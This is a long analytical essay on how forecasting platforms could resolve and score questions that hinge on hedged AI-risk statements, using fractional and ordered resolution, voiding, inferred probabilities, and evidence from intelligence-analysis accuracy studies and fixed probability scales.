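The objection is strongest when an authority rarely uses likelihood terms. The forecast for whether the UK AI Security Institute will call uplift "likely" could stay near zero however capable the models become. For such an authority, the main question should ask about the measurement. If a writer asks about the judgment, the title should name the institute and include the word "judgment", so that readers don't quote the forecast as the probability that AI helps novices build weapons.

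## Can a hedged statement settle a question at a percentage?

A yes/no phrase table resolves both "roughly even chance" and "remote" to No, although on the US scale the first is at least nine times as probable as the second. Fractional resolution preserves the difference by settling the question at a value between 0 and 1. The rules convert the authority's phrase into a number, q, and score each forecast, p, by its squared distance from q. If "likely" converts to 0.675, a forecaster who said 60% scores (0.6 − 0.675)² = 0.006, and one who said 20% scores 0.226. When q is 0 or 1, the result is an ordinary Brier score.

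### Why the best forecast is an average

A forecaster doesn't know q in advance, but she can list the values it might take and give each a probability. Call the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities, m. This is the expected value of q. The distance between p and q is then (p − m) + (m − q). Squaring it and averaging over everything q might turn out to be, which the letter E stands for, gives:

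E[(p − q)²] = (p − m)² + 2(p − m) × E[m − q] + E[(m − q)²]

The middle term is zero because the mean of q is m. The last term is the variance of q, which the forecaster can't change. She controls only (p − m)², which is smallest when p = m.

The same holds for the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln p if a question resolves Yes and −ln(1 − p) if it resolves No. A platform can extend it to fractions by treating the question as Yes with weight q and No with weight 1 − q, which makes the penalty −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Averaging replaces q with m. The slope of the average penalty is (p − m) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below m and positive when p is above it, so the penalty is again lowest at p = m.

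The two scores differ in the penalty for a forecaster who matches q exactly, which is zero under the squared score but 0.63 under the logarithmic score when q = 0.675. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) notes that adding a term that depends only on the outcome leaves the best forecast unchanged, so a platform can subtract this penalty. The paper also presents a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage that, under mild conditions, every score that makes the expected value the best forecast is a Bregman function, a family that includes squared error.

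Some natural-looking scores are outside this family. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster assigned to the correct outcome. Someone who believes the chance is 80% would expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 from saying so, but 0.80 from claiming certainty. Plain distance from q has a similar fault, because it rewards forecasting the median instead of the average. If q has a 60% chance of being 0.675 and a 40% chance of being 0.10, the best forecast under plain distance is 0.675, the same as if q were certain to be 0.675.

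Fractional questions also produce misleadingly good Brier scores. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every yes/no question, but only 0.031 on a fractional question when q is 0.675 or 0.325. Platforms therefore shouldn't average the two kinds of question together, because people could then improve their records just by choosing more fractional ones.

### Forecasting a stated belief

*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes two kinds of betting contract that match the two kinds of resolution. A winner-take-all contract pays a fixed sum if an event happens, so its price reveals the market's probability for the event. An index contract pays an amount that varies with a number, such as a candidate's share of the vote, so its price reveals the market's average expectation for that number. Fractional resolution turns a question about uplift into an index contract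 on the institute's stated belief.

A forecaster who is 90% sure that a model gives novices uplift, but certain that the institute will call this "unlikely", should therefore forecast 32.5%. She should use her own view of the model only to help predict what the institute will write.

She can forecast uplift and the institute's statement with the same number in one case, when she expects the institute's probabilities to be right on average for every phrase. For example, models it calls "likely" to provide uplift would do so 67.5% of the time. Her expected value of q then equals her probability of uplift. But "cannot be ruled out" would also need a correct number, which is the share of models described that way that do provide uplift. Nobody knows that share, because hardly any of these cases ever get a definite answer.

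A single average also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is of what the statement will say. A forecast of 50% could mean that she is certain the institute will write "roughly even chance", or that she expects it to either affirm or deny the claim outright but can't tell which. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that a family of winner-take-all contracts, one for each possible threshold, reveals almost the whole probability distribution.

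### How the coding moves the forecast

A forecaster might expect the institute to write "likely" with probability 0.5, "cannot be ruled out" with probability 0.3 and "unlikely" with probability 0.2. The midpoint of the US band for "likely" (55–80%) is 0.675, and the midpoint for "unlikely" (20–45%) is 0.325. "Cannot be ruled out" has no band, so the question writer has to choose a number for it.

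The best forecast is 0.5 × 0.675 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.325 = 0.4325 if the writer chooses 0.10, and 0.5525 if the writer chooses 0.50. The forecaster's beliefs about the model and the institute are the same in both cases, but her answer moves by 12 percentage points, from below even odds to above.

The forecast shifts by the probability of the hedge multiplied by the gap between the two codes, here 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 points. AI assessors hedge more often than this forecaster expects. If the chance of "cannot be ruled out" were 80%, the same disagreement over its code would move the forecast by 32 points, and the published number would mostly reflect the question writer's choice of code.

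A writer can defend several numerical codes for the phrase. The National Intelligence Council's 2007 definition puts it below even odds, which suggests a code of 0.25 and a forecast of 0.4775. When the phrase means that experts can't estimate the probability, the allowed range is 0% to 100%. The midpoint is 0.50, but using that number turns "we don't know" into "the chances are even", and the IPCC tells its authors not to confuse the two.

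A resolver could try to score forecasts against the whole range instead. A 40% forecast would then have a squared distance anywhere from 0 to 0.36, which doesn't help rank forecasters. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which the forecaster's belief is a set of probabilities. It cites earlier impossibility results for deterministic scoring rules of this kind and proposes a framework to get around them. That framework is designed for imprecise forecasts, so it doesn't supply the missing q here, where the outcome is imprecise.

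Even terms with a defined probability range have different midpoints on different scales. The midpoint for "likely" is 0.675 on the US scale but 0.83 on the IPCC's (66–100%). The IPCC midpoint is probably too high, since an IPCC "likely" often suggests a probability below 90%. Capping the range at 90%, as European food-safety assessors do, gives 0.78. In the example, switching from US to IPCC midpoints while leaving "cannot be ruled out" at 0.50 raises the best forecast from 55% to 60%. The change is modest because the midpoint for "likely" rises while the midpoint for "unlikely" falls.

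Midpoints fit actual usage better in the middle of the scale than at the ends. The analysts surveyed by Ho and colleagues put "likely" close to its US midpoint, but "almost certain" well below its midpoint of 0.97.

The damage to scores is smaller than the damage to the headline number. A forecaster who assumes a code of 0.10 when the rules use 0.50 loses 0.12² = 0.014 on average. This is small, but it nearly doubles the 0.019 she would expect to lose with a perfect forecast. Mistaking 43% or 55% for the probability of uplift could be a more serious error. Fractional resolution therefore works best when the authority publishes its own probabilities, because the question writer then doesn't have to invent codes.

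### The same beliefs under other rules

The alternatives also change what the forecaster should say. In each row, she holds the beliefs from the example: 50% for "likely", 30% for "cannot be ruled out" and 20% for "unlikely".

| Rule | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Fractional, with "cannot be ruled out" at 0.10 | 43% |
| Yes/no, with only "likely" counting as Yes | 50% |
| Fractional, with "cannot be ruled out" at 0.50 | 55% |
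| "Likely" is Yes, "unlikely" is No, and "cannot be ruled out" pays half | 65% |
| "Likely" is Yes, "unlikely" is No, and "cannot be ruled out" voids the question | 71% |

The yes/no cut-off gives the easiest of these numbers to explain, since 50% is the chance that the institute writes "likely". Phrases don't need codes, only a decision about which side of the cut-off each one falls on. But "cannot be ruled out" and "unlikely" then count as the same result.

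Ordered outcomes distinguish those two without assigning a number to either. The forecaster gives 20% to "unlikely", 30% to "left open" and 50% to "likely". The platform then applies the ranked probability score, which adds up the probabilities from the lowest outcome to the highest and sums the squared errors in these running totals.

Suppose the institute writes "cannot be ruled out", which the rules place in the middle category, "left open". The forecaster's running totals are 0.2 after "unlikely" and 0.5 after "left open". The correct totals are 0 and 1, so her score is (0.2 − 0)² + (0.5 − 1)² = 0.29. This is the sum of two Brier scores, because she in effect gave an 80% chance that the statement would rank above "unlikely", which it did, and a 50% chance that it would reach "likely", which it didn't. Reporting her true probabilities gives her the best expected score on each of these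 yes/no questions, so it also gives her the best expected total.

The question writer still has to rank the phrases, and one that means "we can't estimate the chance" doesn't really belong between "unlikely" and "likely". But the ranking affects only the scores. If the writer moved "cannot be ruled out" to the bottom, the forecaster would still give it 30%. Under fractional resolution, a new code for the phrase would change her forecast. The drawback is that readers get three numbers instead of one.

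### What voiding does to the record

A question writer can also void the question whenever a hedge appears, rather than classify it. No one then gets a bad score because of a disputed reading, but the remaining questions are no longer a fair sample.

In the example, voiding the question if the institute hedges leaves only "likely" and "unlikely", so the best forecast is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 71%. The platform still rewards honest forecasts, but they are now forecasts of the chance of "likely" given that the institute doesn't hedge. The forecaster can ignore how probable the hedge is, even though that may be the most important thing she knows about the institute.

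The distortion grows as hedging becomes more common. If a forecaster gives "likely" a 5% chance, "unlikely" 1% and a hedge 94%, she should forecast 83%. A reader could easily take that figure to mean that a finding of uplift is imminent, when the forecaster gives it a 5% chance.

Metaculus warns about an extreme form of this problem. If a question has no clear way to resolve No, it can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled, so forecasters should answer close to 100% whatever they believe about the event. A question about AI uplift could end up like this if institutes announced positive findings plainly but wrote "cannot be ruled out" in every other case.

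Voiding also distorts track records. Experts tend to hedge when the evidence is thin or mixed, so the questions left after voiding come disproportionately from cases with clear evidence. A good average on those questions is weak evidence of how a forecaster would do on the harder ones. This distortion arises because the reason for voiding a question is closely related to its answer, whereas voiding questions at random would be harmless.

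### Inferring probabilities from prose

Intelligence researchers have a method for assigning numbers to statements whose wording no probability scale covers. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) wanted to score published predictions, such as the intelligence company Stratfor's prediction that an Iranian cleric had "a fair chance" of winning a seat in an assembly.

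The researchers first extracted every unconditional forecast from a document, keeping the original wording even when it was vague. Several readers then gave each forecast a probability based on what the text conveyed, not on their own opinions, and the researchers averaged the answers. Separate raters, who saw neither the document nor the probabilities, investigated whether each event had happened. The researchers could then compare each forecast's average probability with the outcome, as they would for any numerical forecast.

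Lehner and colleagues applied the method to 14 documents, including the published judgments of two US National Intelligence Estimates. The readers were professionals, mostly with experience in intelligence or policy. For all but one of the 237 forecasts, a majority of readers felt able to give a probability. The three who read everything agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, but some consistently gave higher probabilities than others, with one reader averaging 71% and another 62%.

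The raters had more trouble, agreeing 79% of the time when two of them both gave a definite answer. If their mistakes were independent, each was right about 88% of the time, since both would then be right or both wrong in 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of cases. The same calculation could estimate how reliable two resolvers are, but the estimate would be too high if both misread a phrase in the same way.

Only 187 of the forecasts received an outcome, which in effect voided the other 50, about a fifth of the total. One of these came from a 2007 estimate on Iraq that described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven. Three readers put the chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 50% and 30%, and the two raters disagreed about whether it had. Vague wording can make it hard to tell both how likely a forecast says an event is and whether the event happened, and voiding removes such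 cases from the record.

Hindsight could also have affected the probabilities, because readers assessed 11 of the documents years after the events. To check for this, Lehner and colleagues compared those documents with three Stratfor documents from 2011 that readers had assessed near the start of the forecast period. The older documents would have looked more accurate if readers had adjusted their answers to fit what happened, but they did not. This is modest reassurance, because the newer group had only 52 forecasts.

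Lehner and colleagues put little weight on the average distance between probability and outcome. Writers of such reports mostly discuss events that are fairly probable but hard to predict. If every forecast in a report is 75% and exactly three-quarters of the events happen, the average distance is still 0.375. Changing every forecast to 100% would reduce it to 0.25, even though the forecasts would then be overconfident. Metaculus' example of a bad score has the same fault. The researchers relied instead on calibration, which measures whether events given a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time.

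Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, used the method to compare prose forecasts with market prices. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports as questions on a prediction market inside the intelligence community, and had experienced analysts who weren't trading there infer the reports' probabilities.

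In these studies the inferred probability is the forecast, and the outcome is what happened in the world. Fractional resolution would use the inferred probability as the outcome. Each member of a panel could read an institute's report and estimate the probability of uplift it conveys, and the average would become q. The panel could interpret phrases that no scale defines and take the neighbouring sentences into account. But an average of 50% could again come from readers who all see an even chance or from readers who disagree, and a panel of people like the 71% reader would settle questions at higher percentages than a panel of people like the 62% reader. The panel would also have to work without seeing the forecasts or having a stake in them.

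### What the platforms allow

Metaculus doesn't offer fractional resolution for yes/no questions. A question writer could approximate it with a numeric question, which resolves to a value, such as "What probability of uplift will the institute state?" A group of yes/no questions, one for each threshold, would work roughly like a question with ordered outcomes.

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, lets a question's creator resolve it as "PARTIAL" at any percentage if the outcome seems to lie between Yes and No, although the site recommends a full Yes or No unless there is a good justification. Creators may use their own judgment, so a question about a hedged statement should list the percentage for each hedging phrase before trading starts. Otherwise bettors are also predicting which percentage the creator will pick. Only moderators and staff can void a market.

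Polymarket has used only one fractional resolution. As of May 2026, its *Resolution* page listed a rare "Unknown/50-50" outcome, under which Yes and No tokens each pay $0.50. According to Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3*, this outcome is for markets that no one can resolve verifiably, and traders in controversial markets sometimes push for it when it doesn't apply. The payment doesn't measure how probable the event was. It also differs from voiding the market, because someone who bought a Yes token at $0.90 loses $0.40 instead of getting a refund.

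Kalshi has settled an unclear case at the market's own price. Its customers had bet more than $47 million on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B danced, but it was unclear whether she sang. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Kalshi paid $0.26 to holders of Yes and $0.74 to holders of No, the last prices before it paused trading. Polymarket resolved a similar market as Yes, which some users disputed. The law firm Steptoe explains that Kalshi relied on a rule that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities its contract doesn't address. Kalshi also uses the last fair price for some abandoned football games.

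A market price is a poor substitute for interpreting the authority's words, because the forecasts then help to determine the outcome. Traders who expect a hedge, and expect Kalshi's treatment of it, would be betting on what other traders will pay. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, uses a similar substitute, but with less risk because it's temporary. It scores forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, then rescores them once the question resolves. While a question is open, a system can do well by copying the crowd. If an institute's hedge meant that the question never got a proper answer, copying would permanently remain the best strategy.

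## Would a fixed probability scale improve AI risk assessments?

Question writers would have less need for phrase tables and invented codes if AI risk assessors stated probabilities on a published scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, already does this in its assessments of how AI is changing cyberattacks, using the same Probability Yardstick as other British intelligence analysts.

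### An assessment that settles a question

In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means 25–35%.

If a forecasting question had asked whether the NCSC's latest judgment at the end of May 2025 would call such attacks at least likely by 2027, a resolver could answer No from this one sentence. A question with ordered outcomes would resolve to "judged unlikely", and one with fractional resolution would resolve to 0.30. A resolver could not reach any of these answers from Anthropic's statement that it could not "confidently rule out" uplift.

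The scale defines the probability but not the event, so for a question about the attacks themselves, a resolver would still have to decide what counts as "fully automated" and "advanced", and whether "to 2027" includes 2027. The next sentence in the assessment is also a problem because it states without hedging that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", although the NCSC says it uses the yardstick for every judgment. If full automation has a 25–35% chance, it can't be certain that attackers will still be needed.

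An older judgment shows the same limit. In January 2024, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* stated that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. That period is over, but a rise in attacks wouldn't be enough to confirm the judgment. The claim is that AI caused an increase, and nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without AI.

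Assessors can also use a scale mostly for claims that are unlikely to be wrong. The key judgments of the 2025 assessment contain seven likelihood terms, and five of them are "almost certainly". One of the five applies to the claim that AI will continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective. An assessor could build an excellent record with such claims without telling readers much. The judgment on full automation is more useful because informed people could have disagreed with it.

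### What happens to the word in a headline

The NCSC still uses likelihood terms. In its 2026 annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls AI "unlikely" to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

Publicity sometimes changes or drops the yardstick's terms. Before the review's launch in November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC would call a use of AI-powered malware "highly likely", or 80–90% on the yardstick. In the headline of Constantin (2026), *NCSC annual review*, AI malware was "likely" to hit British infrastructure by 2028, which would be 55–75%. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), said Britain "will likely face"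 such attacks, but the headline omitted "likely". The NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), described Britain as "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years.

Some of these versions may reflect different judgments. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence research institute RUSI, reports an NCSC assessment that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. A resolver should therefore use the formal assessment and ignore the headlines, including the authority's own.

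The NCSC's probability scale comes from the intelligence profession, not from AI safety. No AI safety institute is known to have adopted or proposed a fixed scale, nor is the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI.

### How accurate are official forecasts?

The best argument for a scale is that it lets people check how accurate the assessors are. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* for 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government.

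From March 2005 to December 2011, the analysts attached a number from 0 to 10 to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. "Very unlikely", for instance, could appear with 1 out of 10. Two outside experts later determined what had happened and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked. The final set contained 1,514 forecasts.

The analysts did very well. In 94% of cases, they gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened, or 50% or below to one that didn't. Their average Brier score was 0.074, whereas forecasting the overall rate of such events every time would have scored 0.240. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts.

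The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because they stayed too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the forecasts further from 50%, for example from 75% to 90%, would have reduced the gap to about 5 points. They chose this correction using the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones, and they advised other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records. An agency needs such records to discover that its "likely" should have been "very likely".

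In the same study, about 16% of the forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the analysts' unit considered too imprecise to convert. If a reader takes "might" to mean 50%, the forecast's Brier score will be 0.25 whatever happens, more than three times the analysts' average (lower scores are better).

The analysts' numbers did not appear in the finished reports, but a scale can also make published words checkable. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) converted terms such as "likely" into numbers. They could score 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, which were again well calibrated but underconfident.

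These results may not carry over to AI risk assessors. Most of the Canadian forecasts concerned political events within about a year, and Mandel and Barnes excluded conditional judgments and those that explained past or current events. AI risk assessors may need to judge claims about the present, such as "this model gives novices uplift", and conditional claims, such as "without safeguards, it would help an attacker". An assessor could be well calibrated on forecasts that resolve but badly calibrated on the judgments that matter most.

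### How much precision is worth having

Describing a probability in words can also lose information that the writer already had. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

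Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), who recount this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured the loss in accuracy across 888,328 forecasts. The forecasts came from 1,832 people who answered 380 questions on world politics for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. On the US intelligence scale, for example, a forecast of 72% would become 67.5%.

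The table shows how much worse the scores became, on average. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The US directive's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, like "we assess" and its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% |

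The largest percentages look large partly because superforecasters' scores were close to zero. If someone gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Rounding that forecast to the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands, about 7%, raises the score to 0.005, or 50 times as much. Rounding to the official US scale reduces accuracy less because that scale has a narrow band at each end.

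Ordinary forecasters therefore lose very little accuracy by using seven well-chosen bands instead of exact percentages. Most of the gain comes from having more than two or three bands. This matters for AI because saying only whether a model crosses a threshold gives readers just two categories. If assessors have a more detailed view, even a simple scale could preserve much of it.

The comparison has limits. The forecasters all answered in percentages, so Friedman and colleagues simulated the use of words instead of testing it. The forecasters were volunteers, they made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and none of the questions was about the present.

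### Is the precision bogus?

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", would have rejected a fixed probability scale. One accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". In 2007, the National Intelligence Council declined to use numbers for a similar reason, saying they would "imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman and colleagues quote a textbook's question about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, other than the analyst's greater conviction.

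If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, forecasting 60% instead of 70% raises the average Brier score by 0.01. This loss is small but measurable, and the tournament showed that people could make such distinctions with some success. Precision is bogus if it doesn't improve forecasts, and researchers can test whether it does.

Kent took the danger of false precision seriously. When officials demanded figures that nobody could estimate, his office sometimes supplied them as "assumptions for planning". It once overprinted the tables in red with an instruction not to use them without the warnings, in case the pages became separated. A number in a system card is even easier to separate from its caveats, since anyone can post a screenshot of it. A range such as 20–40% would still show some of the uncertainty in the screenshot.

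### The experiment of 1976

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried using percentages half a century ago. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how senior defence officials had complained about phrases such as "hostilities possibly will". The title comes from Samuel Wilson, who soon became the agency's director and thought that if weather forecasters could be more precise, analysts could too.

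In January 1976, the DIA began to print two ratings in some of its reports. A percentage gave the probability that a judgment was right, and a letter from A to C gave the analyst's confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers of one series and received 128 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages, which increased their confidence in the information, but few liked the letters. In July, the DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in that series.

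The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years. Marchio found no definitive record of why it ended. The most likely reason is that its supporters left, including the deputy secretary of defense in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor had doubted that anyone could express uncertainty this way or that it would be useful. An April 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little demand for numerical scales. Some analysts also feared that readers would think percentages based on hunches were more precise than they were.

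None of this shows the percentages were wrong. According to one analyst who took part, the agency didn't consistently track whether its judgments came true, and some analysts had too little training. Only 17% of readers replied to the survey, so it is weak evidence that the percentages were popular. But the experiment suggests that a scale won't last if it depends on a few enthusiasts and produces no record of accuracy to persuade sceptics.

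### Seven bands or four

A more practical complaint is that analysts won't use a complicated scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, the former analyst who found that assessments rarely followed the US framework proposes cutting its seven bands to four. The analyst recalls debates over "likely" versus "very likely" whose outcome would have made no difference to the reader, and argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points.

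Friedman and colleagues didn't test four bands, but their results suggest that the loss would fall between the losses for three and seven. Four bands could still be an improvement if analysts used them, because analysts who ignore the official seven-band scale and write only "likely" or "unlikely" are in effect using two.

The NCSC's 2025 assessment is evidence that a seven-term scale can be practical. It is only a few pages long but uses every term in the yardstick except "highly unlikely". The proposed scale also has a drawback for resolvers, because it defines "possible" as 30–50%. Kent reserved that word for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and AI assessors would still need a way to describe such events.

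### Risks too rare to check

The case against a fixed scale is strongest for catastrophic misuse, because nobody has data on AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate, and an assessor's track record may never be long enough to check their accuracy.

Suppose an institute assesses ten models and gives each a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. If the institute is right and the risks are independent, there is a 90% chance that none of the models contributes to one. If the true risk is 3% for each model, that chance is 74%, and if it is 10%, the chance is 35%. So if none of the ten contributed to a catastrophe, we would learn little about whether the institute had understated the risk.

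The verbal scales are also crude for very low probabilities. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI. Both figures are a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, so a report that used only that term would not show the fivefold increase. On the US scale, 0.3% is below the lowest band.

Finer numbers would help only if assessors could tell such small probabilities apart. When Friedman and colleagues rounded extreme forecasts (below about 14% or above 86%) to the midpoint of their band, the median score across all forecasters improved slightly, but the superforecasters' scores got 32% worse. Some forecasters, though not many, seem able to make fine distinctions near zero, but the study tested them on questions about politics rather than engineered viruses.

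Defenders of a scale can reply that forecasting can still work without past cases. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the same tournaments, in which researchers scored forecasts on hundreds of separate events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. Although each event was unique, the researchers could judge a forecaster's skill across all the questions.

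AI assessors could do something similar with the steps that lead to a catastrophe. An institute might state the probability that the next laboratory trial will find that novices' success doubled, or that outsiders will defeat a model's safeguards within six months. These events are common enough to produce a track record. Persistent failure to forecast them would be a good reason to distrust the institute's estimate for a catastrophe, though skill at forecasting them wouldn't prove that estimate right.

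### Does a precaution need a probability?

Another reason for AI developers to avoid numbers is that they may not need them to decide what to do. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a catastrophe that would cost L, they are worth having whenever the probability of the catastrophe is above C/L. If the catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as the safeguards, that threshold is 1%. A developer who is sure that the risk is above 1% doesn't need to work out whether it is 5% or 50% to make this decision, and could better spend the time on the safeguards.

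This argument is sound for the developer, but others use the same assessment to make different decisions. A government might require a licence at 10% and block a release at 30%. A laboratory supplier deciding whether to screen customers more carefully has its own threshold. Neither can compare the risk with its thresholds if the developer says only that it is taking precautions, and a forecaster can't work out the probability either.

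The argument also depends on an unstated probability. To know that a risk is above 1%, the developer needs at least a rough estimate, which it could publish as "above 1%".

### Why assessors might still choose vague words

Under the heading "The Lurking Weasel", Kent discussed phrases that let analysts avoid responsibility, such as "appears", "suggests" and "indicates". These words leave out who drew the inference and how strong the evidence was. An AI developer who writes "results suggest possible uplift" gets the same protection, because it can claim to have given a warning if an attack follows without having predicted one.

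The Canadian forecasts contain some evidence of caution under pressure. Analysts were more underconfident about harder questions and about matters important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest this is because analysts had to defend their work to several sceptical audiences. But if the analysts had cared only about avoiding blame, they would have often given probabilities between 40% and 60%, and they rarely did.

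An AI developer could have more at stake. Suppose a law required costly safeguards whenever a developer judged uplift "likely", with a threshold of 55%. A developer who believed the probability was 57% could write "roughly even chance" and avoid the safeguards. Scoring its forecasts would hardly discourage this, because reporting 50% instead of 57% would worsen its expected Brier score by only 0.07², or about 0.005, while the safeguards might delay a release by months.

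A company might also overstate a danger to advertise how capable its model is or to support rules that would burden its competitors. Prediction markets add another incentive, because anyone who helps draft an assessment could bet on its wording or leak it. These incentives exist with vague wording too, but with a published scale, assessors would know exactly how much they had to change an estimate to get the wording they wanted.

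The Canadian analysts didn't face this problem, since their numbers didn't trigger any automatic action and the public never saw them. Their accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how accurate published numbers would be if they triggered regulation. One remedy is to have assessors record their probabilities before anyone decides on safeguards and give the record to an outside auditor, who later publishes the scores. Another is to use assessors who don't profit from the release. Neither would stop a determined company from choosing assessors who are likely to give it favorable numbers.

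### Stating the decision, the probability and the evidence separately

AI assessors could avoid much of the confusion by making three separate statements. A developer might write:

> We will release the model with our stronger safeguards. We estimate a 20–40% chance that it would at least double novices' success in the laboratory. The evidence is limited because our only trial had 40 participants and tested an earlier version of the model.

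A resolver could use this paragraph to settle several kinds of question. A question about stronger safeguards would resolve as Yes if the release goes ahead, and a question about whether the developer judged uplift likely would resolve as No. Readers wouldn't have to guess whether "treat as" reflected a belief or a precaution. METR already separated the risk from the evidence in its review of Anthropic.

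The format follows the US rule that analysts should keep likelihood and confidence separate, with two changes. The assessor gives the likelihood as a number, because readers often ignore a scale printed elsewhere. The assessor also describes the evidence in a sentence instead of grading it, because the DIA's readers had little use for letter grades and anyone can understand "one trial with 40 participants."

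An assessor who can't narrow the probability could write "5–90%" or state that no estimate is possible. Either would disappoint people who want a clear answer, but would be more informative than "cannot be ruled out". The assessor should also define the event clearly enough for someone else to test whether it happened. For example, it is easier to check whether success doubled in a specified trial than whether "the model has the CB-1 capability".

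A fixed probability scale would not remove the incentive to shade a number, and a company's lawyers may object to publishing any number. The scale also hasn't been properly tested. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that intelligence agencies adopted many of their standards on the advice of influential insiders and never checked whether they worked. An AI institute could avoid that mistake by asking its assessors to write assessments both with and without the scale for a year, showing each version to different readers, and comparing what the readers understood. It could also score the numbers as the events resolved, which the DIA never did consistently.
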